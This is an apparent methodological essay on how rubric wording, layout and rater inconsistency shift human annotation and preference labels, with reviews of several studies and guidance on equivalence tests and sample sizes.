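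Fatigue is another possible explanation for the results from the two layouts in which annotators went through the tweets twice. In both, annotators applied a label more often when they judged it on the first pass. The share labeled offensive language was 59.0% on a first pass and 54.4% on a second. For hate speech, the shares were 33.5% and 31.8%. Tired annotators who look less carefully would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test for fatigue.

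#### Majority labels from three annotators

The shares describe all the labels together, but an organisation usually needs one label for each item. Kern and colleagues therefore took the majority of the three labels for each tweet and compared these majority labels between layouts. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech.

Two layouts with an alpha of 0.65 for offensive language gave different majority labels to about 17% of tweets, assuming that roughly half the tweets had a majority for "offensive". These differences can't all be attributed to the layout, because two panels can reach different majorities even under the same layout. If 60% of the population would call a tweet offensive, the majorities of two panels of three people will differ about 46% of the time. At 80%, they will differ about 19% of the time.

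The researchers also deliberately chose many difficult tweets. In an earlier labelling of the same corpus, three annotators had disagreed about nearly two-thirds of the tweets in the sample. Since Kern and colleagues didn't repeat any layout with new annotators, we cannot say exactly how often two panels would have disagreed even with the same layout.

Their results allow an indirect comparison. For offensive language, the four layouts that separated the labels agreed with each other better (an average alpha of 0.72) than any of them agreed with the single screen (average 0.65). On the same assumption as before, the majority labels would differ on about 14% of tweets between two of those four layouts, and on about 18% between one of them and the single screen. Each comparison involves the same small panels, so the extra 4 percentage points are probably due to the single screen. The remaining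 14% could come from chance, from differences among the other four layouts or from both.

#### Models trained on the labels

Kern and colleagues then used the labels from each layout to train BERT, an early language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They trained the models on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. They used every individual label instead of each tweet's majority label, so each model learned from 6,750 labels.

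For offensive language, models trained on labels from the four separated layouts made very similar predictions, with alphas between 0.86 and 0.90. They agreed less with the model trained on single-screen labels, with alphas between 0.68 and 0.75. The difference made by the single screen therefore also appeared in the models' predictions, as we would expect of an effect that pushes many annotators in the same direction.

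The models' predictions agreed with each other much more than the majority labels did. For hate speech, alpha was at most 0.60 between majority labels and at least 0.75 between the models' predictions. One plausible reason is that a model learns patterns from thousands of labels, so individual annotators' errors tend to average out. If so, much of the disagreement about hate speech was noise. However, all the models started from the same version of BERT, which would also make their predictions more alike, whatever the labels.

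The layout had a smaller effect on how well models ranked tweets. Kern and colleagues measured ranking by the probability that a model scores a tweet with the label higher than a tweet without it. Across test labels from all five layouts, this probability was between 0.85 and 0.87 for offensive language and between 0.79 and 0.81 for hate speech. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts. These results fit better with a change in how readily annotators applied a label than with each model learning a distinct concept of offensiveness from its layout. If the models had learned distinct concepts, we would expect each to do best on labels from its own layout.

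### Near-synonyms in a vague instruction

The studies by Kern and by Li leave the main question almost unchanged. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) changes how the question describes what annotators should look for. Annotators read a text and its correct label, such as a film review labeled positive, and marked the important words. Researchers compare these marks with the words that a program identifies as the reasons for a model's decision.

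Earlier projects had described importance in several ways, so Chiang and Lee wrote four versions of the instruction. They told annotators to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either supported the answer or were "critical for predicting" it. A fifth version gave a precise test, which was to mark a word if removing it would make the annotator less confident in the answer. For each version, three annotators marked each of 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions.

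| Instruction | Share of words marked in reviews | Share of words marked in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% |

Annotators marked different amounts of text under the four vague wordings, but without a consistent pattern. Of the four, "words critical for predicting" led to the least marking in reviews and the most in questions. The researchers expected "parts" to encourage longer selections than "words", but it did not. In the error model for labels, these differences look more like an item-by-wording effect, with items grouped by type of text, than a common effect.

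Differences between annotators could also explain the result. Chiang and Lee selected people who had done well on similar tasks, but do not report randomly assigning them to the instructions. If a few people did much of the work under one version of the instructions, their habits would look like an effect of its wording.

The precise test had a clearer effect. Annotators who used it marked the least in both types of text, and for film reviews they also agreed with each other the most. But it reduced the ambiguity partly by asking for something narrower. A word can support an answer without being needed for it, because other words may support the same answer. A review that calls a film "superb", "moving" and "unforgettable" would still seem positive if any one of the three were removed.

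Chiang and Lee also showed some annotators examples to copy. Annotators with the same written instruction marked 36% of the words in reviews when the examples marked only a few essential words, and 45% when the examples marked complete phrases. Agreement among annotators did not improve. The choice of examples can therefore change the labels, although organisations often add examples to a rubric to explain what they already mean.

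These differences also affected the scores of explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's decision. Chiang and Lee compared the words chosen by five such methods with the annotators' marks on film reviews. One method, Integrated Gradient, had an agreement score between 0.35 and 0.42 under the four vague wordings, and 0.47 under the precise one. It ranked first when annotators marked "parts" that "support" the answer, but third when they marked "parts" that were "critical". Some gaps between methods were only 0.01 or 0.02 on 100 reviews, so chance could easily have changed the ranking.

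### A deliberate change of question

A pairwise label depends partly on which merits raters weigh most, such as accuracy or clarity. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to influence that choice by changing the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's preferences. Their raters compared two short paths of a vehicle on a map, so the results may not apply to comparisons of language models' written answers.

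Raters learned the rules of a simple delivery game before they labelled anything. Moving normally costs a point, coins are worth a point each, and reaching the destination earns 50 points. Each rater then answered one of three questions about pairs of paths:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers intended the first question to be neutral, the second to make raters compare the points earned along each path, and the third to make them compare each path with the best possible play.

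Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from its destination and can take either of two three-move paths. The first collects two coins but ends 11 moves from the destination, while the second collects none and ends 7 moves away. The first path has better immediate outcomes because it earns −1 point and the second earns −3. But if there are no more coins on the way, the vehicle can finish with at most 38 points after the first path and 40 after the second, so the second reflects better decisions.

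The researchers modelled both ways of choosing with the Bradley-Terry formula, but used different scores for each. In this example, the first path leads by 2 points on immediate outcomes and trails by 2 on the quality of decisions. If raters used these scores unchanged, the first path would get about 88% of the votes under the question about immediate outcomes and 12% under the question about decision quality. The two wordings are clearly not equivalent, so a consistent rater should sometimes choose a different path when the wording changes.

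Real raters' labels changed much less. Labels from the question about immediate outcomes fitted the model based on points earned better than labels from the neutral question did. The difference was small but statistically significant. The question about decision-making shifted labels in the intended direction, but not significantly, perhaps because people already tended to judge the quality of decisions when asked what they preferred. Teaching raters to calculate the intended score had a clearer effect than rewording the question, with p-values below 0.01 for both models.

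Only nine people answered each question, and each labelled 50 pairs. The significance test compared individual pairs, so one unusual rater could influence 50 of the comparisons. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants for scoring poorly on a test of the rules or preferring a path with the worst possible ending. Exclusion rates were similar across the three questions (50% to 59%), which makes it less likely that exclusions caused the effect. But the results apply only to people who understood the game well.

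A follow-up experiment showed that the effect of a few extra words can be hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. Ten people answered each question. The researchers intended one version, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make raters consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Labels did not move significantly towards that way of judging, but they did move significantly towards judging the quality of decisions, which was the aim of a different question.

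#### What the system learned from the labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested whether the changes in the labels affected a trained system. They used the labels to estimate how many points each event in the game was worth, without giving the learning program the real values. They calculated the best way to play according to those estimates and scored it by the game's actual rules. On their scale, random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

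In the original game, both altered questions led to near-optimal play more often than the neutral question did, as long as the learning program assumed that annotators judged in the way the question was meant to encourage. Even the question about decision-making had this effect, although it had not changed the labels significantly. Small changes in labels may therefore matter for training, but the researchers judged the improvement in play from graphs and did not report a significance test.

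In the version with tunnels, asking which path people preferred "to start with" also improved the results. The question about decision-making improved them only when the program had many labels to learn from; with few labels, it made no difference or made them worse. Part of the benefit comes from matching the question to the program's assumptions, so a question can produce more useful labels for one learning program without recording people's preferences any better.

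## Studies that compare a rater's own answers

In a within-rater comparison, each person answers under both wordings, so researchers can count the switches in each direction, whereas a split ballot shows only the net change. For the medical query, they could see whether 17 raters in 100 switched away from A and none switched to it, or 37 switched away and 20 switched to it.

The drawback of asking the same rater twice is that the first answer can influence the second. A rater who remembers choosing A may choose it again to save effort or to avoid looking inconsistent, which hides switches the new wording would otherwise have caused. To reduce this problem, researchers can ask the two questions days apart and mix them in with many others. They can also randomise which wording each rater sees first. The first answers then form an ordinary split ballot, which memory of an earlier answer cannot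 affect. If the wording has a smaller effect within raters than in that split ballot, memory or a wish to appear consistent is a likely reason.

Retest noise works in the other direction, because people change some answers even when the question stays the same. Suppose a rater chooses A with probability p under the first wording and q under the second, and each answer is independent of the last. The chance of a switch between wordings is

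p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the researchers had repeated the first wording instead, the chance of a switch would have been 2p(1 − p), and for the second wording it would have been 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two leaves

excess switching = (p − q)²

A rater who chooses A with probability p = 0.9 under the first wording and q = 0.7 under the second switches answers between wordings 34% of the time, but would switch 30% of the time on average if the wording stayed the same. The excess is only 4 points, even though A would lose 20 points of the vote if every rater behaved this way. A switch rate reported without a retest baseline may therefore be mostly noise. The direction of the switches is more informative, because the rater leaves A 27% of the time and joins it 7% of the time, and the difference of 20 points equals p − q.

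### How often people change an answer to the same question

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the facts about them. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people.

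For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often people went against their own usual choice. People did so at most 1% of the time for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and between 12% and 14% of the time for three contested pairs. Two answers from the same person differ more often than this. For example, someone who goes against their usual choice 10% of the time gives different answers on two random occasions about 18% of the time. Based on the average and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers from the same person to a contested pair would differ about 20% of the time.

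Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session, so ordinary raters could be less consistent than these figures suggest if the people who left were less careful.

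Carelessness does not explain the kidney results well. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one contested pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Accidental clicks were probably rare, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

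Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, then used those weights to score both patients in a pair. People were less consistent when the two scores were close. This result is partly circular because the estimates used the repeated pairs, and changing an answer on a pair makes its scores look closer. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from only the other pairs and still found that people were less consistent when the scores were close.

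The changes also extend beyond the repeated pairs. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often two models would choose the same patient. In the larger study, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. A hypothetical participant who followed a fixed rule without error scored only 88.6%, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. The same-person figure was therefore closer to the figure for different people than to the figure for a perfectly consistent participant. The figure for different people is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because their models drew on all their sessions and so contained less error.

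Some of this inconsistency may be a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Pure noise would not depend on the gap. Some participants also came to rely on fewer facts, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. The researchers concluded that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by several of the same researchers, reports that four participants changed their view of whether a fact was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them did so when asked why a patient's dependents mattered.

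### Equivalent requests with different harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100 during conversations.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of similar requests. They used a program to convert each request into a list of numbers and kept the seven pairs whose lists had a similarity above 0.70, where 1 means identical. One researcher judged that the requests were equivalent in three pairs and that one was more harmful than the other in the remaining four.

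Of the 281 times that someone rated both halves of an equivalent pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The three pairs gave very different results:

| Subject of the two requests | Mean harm, first request | Mean harm, second request | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
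| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the second pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their answers by over 30 points, but the mean moved by only about one point because the individual changes almost completely cancelled out. In the reactor pair, about the same share of raters moved that far, and the mean fell by 15 points. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since even if the individual differences had a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of their mean across 91 raters would be about 4. An organisation that looked only at the rate of inconsistency would treat the two pairs as equally troubling, although adding raters would help only with the pair whose changes cancelled out.

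All of these changes were to the item, and every rater answered the same question about harm, so the results apply to rubrics only by analogy. It is also debatable whether the requests in each pair are equivalent. One Goldman Sachs request is for senior executives' degrees in general, and the other is for the chief executive's. They are alike mainly in being harmless. One reactor request is about raising reactivity quickly while "ignoring alarms", and the other is about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A careful rater could interpret the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering.

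The criteria for equivalence also varied. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treated the words "to avoid them" as a sign of good intent that should lower the harm rating, but in the pair about the app, they treated "without exploiting them" as only a difference in wording.

The missing retest baseline is a more serious problem. If each rating contained random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points, two ratings of an identical request would differ by more than 30 points about 17% of the time, which is the rate Ghafouri and colleagues found. But if the error were the same size for everyone, only about half of the pairs would be within 15 points, so any noise that explains the result must be much greater for some raters or requests than for others.

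| Judgement | What changed between answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney pairs with near-unanimous answers (Boerstler and colleagues) | Occasion and layout | 1% or less went against the person's usual choice |
| Contested kidney pairs, larger study (Boerstler and colleagues) | Occasion and layout | 12–14% went against the person's usual choice |
| Six kidney pairs (Keswani and colleagues) | Occasion and layout | 6–20% went against the person's usual choice |
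| Sacrificing some people to save others (a 2023 study that Boerstler and colleagues cite) | Occasion | 8–20% of people changed their answer |
| Equivalent requests (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Wording of the request | 16.7% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a 30-point gap on a scale is different from a reversed choice. But the first four rows show that people often change their answers to hard moral questions when nothing of substance has changed, so the 16.7% rate could have occurred without any effect from wording.

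Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people rated both versions of two requests adapted from PluriHarms. The group's mean rating moved by an average of 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other. About 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the reported spread implies that one pair's mean moved by about 26 points, which could hardly happen if only two of the 15 people moved by 15 points or more.

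The survey also included a change similar to rewording a rubric. One item, about the same reply each time, was worded "How much do you like this answer?" in one version and "How much do you prefer this response?" in the other. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a separate result for that change.

### Four kinds of inconsistent answer

PRISM includes cases in which the same person scored the same reply more than once, but finding them took some filtering. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores on similar prompts, about 55% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, and the rate barely changed whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. That would be strange if the rate measured retest noise, so raters were probably often scoring different replies. At one stage of the filtering, 135 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies.

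They were left with 44 cases in which one person gave the same model's identical reply scores at least 15 points apart. They do not report how many repeated replies received similar scores, so the cases illustrate kinds of inconsistency without showing how common it is. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A normal reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Nobody could plausibly have a preference about it |
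| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | It could seem balanced or evasive |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | The higher score suggests the rater did not read it |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about leaders of insurrections scored 63 and 85 | The values are contested and the scores moderate |

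The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, he found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related from one time to another, and he concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report. A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often lack a ready-made ranking and build one from whatever considerations seem relevant. In John Zaller's 1992 version, people hold many considerations about an issue and sample the ones that come to mind, so they can answer differently on another occasion.

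The researchers classified the PRISM cases by coding each one for the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether criteria for judging the reply conflicted, and whether a stable preference was plausible. They relied heavily on the last of these, and usually called an inconsistency a non-attitude if they could not imagine a preference about the reply.

This makes one of their main findings less informative than it seems. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about subjective questions, contested values or requested tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their types are meaningful, but concede that the type of content informed the classification. A second coder who saw only the scores would have been a better test.

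The greeting's scores also have a more ordinary explanation. A rater who always finds "Hi there! How can I help you today?" perfectly adequate could score it 50 because it is nothing special, or 100 because nothing is wrong with it. That rater has a stable opinion of the reply but no settled idea of what the numbers mean, so the inconsistency arises at the last of the four steps of answering a question.

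### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

The most striking claims in the paper concern pooled labels, and they use a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers had three language models assign the PluriHarms requests to themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated requests, they calculated

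inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the same rater's scores in random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the theme did not affect how much the scores varied. The average ratio was well below 1, so most raters scored requests on the same theme more alike than randomly selected requests.

But requests on the same theme can differ in substance as well as wording. Some privacy requests are trivial and others are dangerous, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher ratio than one who scores them all 80. A high ratio can therefore reflect careful judgment as well as inconsistency.

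Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are also more permissive, so their errors do not cancel out in the pool. The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves, although the researchers sometimes describe them as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half that gap.

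A bounded scale could produce a negative correlation by itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible variance of scores with mean m is m(100 − m), which falls from 2,500 at a mean of 50 to 475 at a mean of 95. Dividing by each rater's own baseline removes the simplest version of the problem, because a rater who scores everything near 100 also has little variance in the random sets.

It doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose there are ten requests whose harm runs from 0 to 90 in steps of 10, and the five worst belong to one theme. A lenient rater reports these values exactly. A severe rater adds 40 points to each but cannot go above 100. Both raters perceive the same differences and are perfectly consistent. The lenient rater's scores in the theme run from 50 to 90, and the ratio is 0.27. The severe rater gives one 90 and four 100s, and the ratio is 0.04. The lenient rater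 therefore looks almost seven times as inconsistent as the severe one, only because the severe rater's scores were capped at 100. In a theme of mild requests the effect would reverse, so its overall direction depends on how many themes are near the top of the scale.

The appendices contain no check for this beyond the rater's own baseline. One way to test it would be to leave out themes with average scores near either end of the scale. Until someone does, the correlation is weak evidence that unstable judgement makes people permissive.

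The appendices show that inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the rater. In a statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that the raters' recorded traits left unexplained, and differences between raters accounted for about a tenth. Age, education, politics and the other recorded traits barely predicted the ratio. This fits the kidney studies, in which the same people were consistent on easy pairs and inconsistent on hard ones, and it makes "inconsistent raters" a less natural category than the comparison of two halves suggests.

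Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. To obtain the majorities, they repeatedly drew five raters at a time and counted a score above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so filtering out the less consistent half flipped about 11% of them. The 18.6% figure appears to add the flips from both halves, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

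Majorities of five also vary by chance, like the majorities of three in the hate speech experiment. Repeating the draws should reduce this error, but the researchers do not report how many labels would flip if they removed a random half of the raters. Without that comparison, the results do not show that inconsistency caused the flips, and they give little guidance on whether filtering raters would help.

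### Inattention and richer models of noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain their raters' inconsistent answers. PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and those who remained rated clear cases sensibly, yet some of them gave equivalent requests scores as far apart as 0 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inattention would not explain why raters in PRISM showed non-attitudes on generic content and constructed preferences on contested content.

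The first reply is only partly convincing. Someone who reads half of each request will still get the clear cases right and make errors on the ones that need careful reading. The second reply relies on a classification that already took the content into account. The response times in the kidney studies are better evidence against inattention, although they come from a different task. The researchers themselves say that inattention probably explains some PRISM cases, including the repeated message that scored 47.

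Another objection is that analysts could keep the unstable answers and model the noise better. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a random-utility model treats this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this interpretation is often right, and it does not require the rater to be reliable. When asked in two contexts, such a rater would give different answers 37.5% of the time.

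They are concerned that the model treats two other cases the same way. A rater with no opinion may also give a mixture of As and Bs, and a rater who follows the wording may choose A under one version and B under another. They would like noise models to represent the systematic part explicitly, and think behavioural research can guide which patterns to include. Estimating that part would require labels collected under more than one wording.

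### No opinion, a new opinion or a different question

When a rater switches between equivalent wordings, at least three explanations are available. The rater may have no opinion, may have formed an opinion while answering, or may hold a stable opinion about a criterion that the two wordings led them to understand differently. Asking each question twice helps to separate them:

| Explanation | Same wording again | Other wording |
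|---|---|---|
| No opinion | The answer changes about as often as chance would predict | It changes about as often, in no particular direction |
| Opinion formed on the spot | The answer changes sometimes, mostly in close cases | It changes more often, towards what the wording brings to mind |
| Stable opinion, different criterion | The answer seldom changes | It changes, and changes back when the first wording returns |

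A real change of mind would look different again, with one switch that lasts whichever wording comes next.

The kidney results fit the second explanation best. People with no opinion would not be 99% consistent on easy pairs, and they would have no reason to waver most where their own weights made the patients nearly equal. For the greetings in PRISM, a lack of opinion is more plausible, though uncertainty about the scale would look the same. A study could check this by offering "no preference" as an answer. If most of the unstable scores turn into "no preference", the raters had been giving opinions because the form required them.

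The table alone may not separate the second explanation from the third, because in both the wording matters more than repetition. Giving both versions the same definition helps to separate them. Suppose raters switch from A to B when "helpful" becomes "useful". If the switching stops once both versions say the word means "the reader can act on it", the raters had been answering different questions. If they still switch, the word itself is more likely to be influencing how they form their judgement.

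Checking a rater's consistency under one wording cannot reveal the third case. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any retest. Harvey and colleagues describe the same gap as the difference between reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity, which is whether it is correct. They also distinguish ambiguity in a task from annotators' errors, and argue that problems with similar effects on the labels can need different fixes. If an organisation replaced its raters because they disagreed over an ambiguous word, the new raters would probably disagree in the same way.

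## How to test whether pooled labels survive rewording

An organisation that wants to know whether its pooled labels would survive rewording has to collect labels under several wordings. It can do so in six steps:

1. Write several wordings of the rubric that are supposed to be equivalent, preferably with more than one author.
2. Ask people who did not write them to search for items that deserve different answers under two of the wordings, and drop or repair any wording for which they find one.
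3. Decide how large a shift in the pooled labels would be tolerable, and record it before anyone starts labelling.
4. Assign raters to the wordings at random, and have every group label the same items.
5. Give one of the wordings to an additional group of fresh raters.
6. Compare the groups, using the additional one to see how far two groups differ when they read the same words.

The judges in the second step need a concrete task. If the organisation only asks whether "helpful" and "useful" mean the same, many may say yes without much thought. If it asks them to describe two replies that a careful rater would rank differently under the two words, they may think of a kind reply that contains nothing the patient can act on. Adding a few pairs that plainly differ, such as "more accurate" and "more polite", also helps, because a judge who calls those equivalent is not reading closely. The judges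 should finish before labelling begins, so that the organisation can't dismiss an unwelcome result by deciding afterwards that the wordings were never equivalent.

The randomly assigned groups should all work over the same days. If one wording goes out on a Monday and another on a Saturday, different kinds of people may sign up, and the comparison will mix differences in their rating habits with the effect of the wording.

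The additional group provides a baseline. The experiment by Li and colleagues lacked one, so its distances between wordings were hard to interpret. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with language models, setting separate budgets for the number of prompts and for repeats of each prompt.

### Four measures and their blind spots

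| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the pooled share | Share of "harmful" labels under one wording minus the share under another | Opposite shifts on different items |
| Excess flip rate | Share of items whose majority differs between two wordings, minus the share that differs between two groups with the same wording | Shifts on items far from an even split |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the items' order under two wordings, next to the similarity under one wording | Equal shifts on all items, and swaps among the top few |
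| Spread across wordings | Standard deviation of the pooled share over all wordings, after removing sampling error | Which wordings and items are responsible |

The pooled share is the easiest to estimate, but it can stay still while individual items move. To catch this, the organisation can take the gap between two groups on each item, square it and average over the items. Suppose each group has 50 raters per item and the votes are nearly even. Two groups with the same wording will then typically differ by about 10 points on an item. If groups with different wordings typically differ by 11.7 points, the wording accounts for

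√(11.7² − 10²) ≈ 6 points

on a typical item. The pooled share could have moved by 6 points or not at all, depending on whether the items moved in the same direction.

Flip rates depend heavily on how many raters vote on each item. Suppose 55% of the population would call an item harmful under one wording and 45% under another. With panels of five, the majorities under the two wordings differ 52% of the time, but two panels given the same wording also differ 48% of the time. With panels of 101, the figures are 74% and 26%, and with panels of 1,001 they are close to 100% and 0%. The gap between the two rates grows from about 3 points to nearly 100, although the wording has the same effect on people throughout. An organisation should calculate the flip rate for the panel size it uses, and be wary of comparing it with a rate from elsewhere.

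A rank correlation can stay high even when the top-ranked system changes. If 100 systems are ranked and the best two trade places, Spearman's correlation between the two orders is 0.99999. Noise also lowers the correlation, even if the wording has no effect, so a correlation of 0.85 between wordings is evidence that the wording matters if repeating the same wording gives 0.98, but not if it gives 0.86. A company that wants to pick the best system should also report how often the top-ranked system changes.

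The spread across wordings comes closest to measuring the variation that extra raters cannot reduce. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) uses a related measure for language models, the average agreement between the labels from each pair of 20 rewordings. A few wordings give only a rough estimate of the spread. If wording effects follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate based on five wordings. With 20 wordings, the range is about 0.8 to 1.5 times. Wordings written by one author also reflect that author's habits, so they cannot represent all the wordings that other people might have chosen.

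### Showing that a shift is small

Suppose 52% of one group and 50% of another choose A, and the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the labels are robust. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) warn in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that the shift may be negligible, or the study may be too small or too noisy to detect a shift that matters. Hiring very few raters makes a non-significant result more likely, even if the rewording has a real effect.

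An equivalence test assumes that rewording caused a shift too large to ignore unless the data show otherwise. The organisation first chooses a margin, such as 5 points in either direction. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true shift is at least +5 points and that it is at most −5 points. If it rejects both, it can conclude that the shift is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, it gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely inside the margin.

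The table shows what happens to an observed difference of 2 points as the groups get larger, with one label from each rater.

| Raters per wording | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Shift smaller than 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −3.8 to 7.8 points | p = 0.57 | Not established |
| 4,000 | 0.2 to 3.8 points | p = 0.07 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 points | p = 0.005 | Yes |

The results in the first two rows are both non-significant, but only the second supports a claim of robustness. In the last row, the wording has a real effect, but it is too small to matter by the organisation's own standard. Tomek and colleagues also describe this combination.

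The conclusion then depends on the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends specifying it in advance, since anyone who sees the results first can pick a margin wide enough for them to pass. There is no universal rule for its size. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where researchers have used 9 mm on a 100 mm scale because that is the difference at which patients start to say they feel slightly better. For preference labels, a natural basis for the margin is the share of items whose majority would change. If votes are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the organisation can accept a changed majority on one item in twenty, it can tolerate a uniform shift of 5 points. If votes are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, the same standard allows a shift of only 1 point.

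A wide margin makes it easy to declare two versions equivalent. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* reports that four versions of a test were equivalent in response time, with a margin of 0.6 standard deviations. When raters are split almost evenly, a single vote has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so the same margin would be about 30 points. A response preferred by 64% of raters under one wording and 36% under another would then count as having equivalent labels.

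An organisation can claim that three or more wordings all agree within the margin only if every pair passes the test. The pooled share can pass even when labels on different items shift in opposite directions, so the typical shift per item needs its own margin.

### How many raters the test needs

To detect a shift of size δ between two groups of different people, when each person gives one label, the organisation needs about

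n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

raters for each wording. Here p is the share who choose A, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. For a shift of 5 points near an even split, n is about 1,570, or 3,140 people in all. Half the shift would take four times as many.

Far fewer people are needed if the same raters answer under both wordings, because raters who do not switch add no noise to the difference. If ψ is the share who switch in either direction, the usual formula, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* applies to two screening tools, is

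n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

If 20% of raters switch labels and the pooled result shifts by 5 percentage points, about 625 raters are enough to detect the shift. Of these, 125 would switch, about 78 in one direction and 47 in the other. McNemar's test divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their sum, which here gives 31/√125, or about 2.8. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that this simple version has more power than the exact test that many textbooks recommend for small samples.

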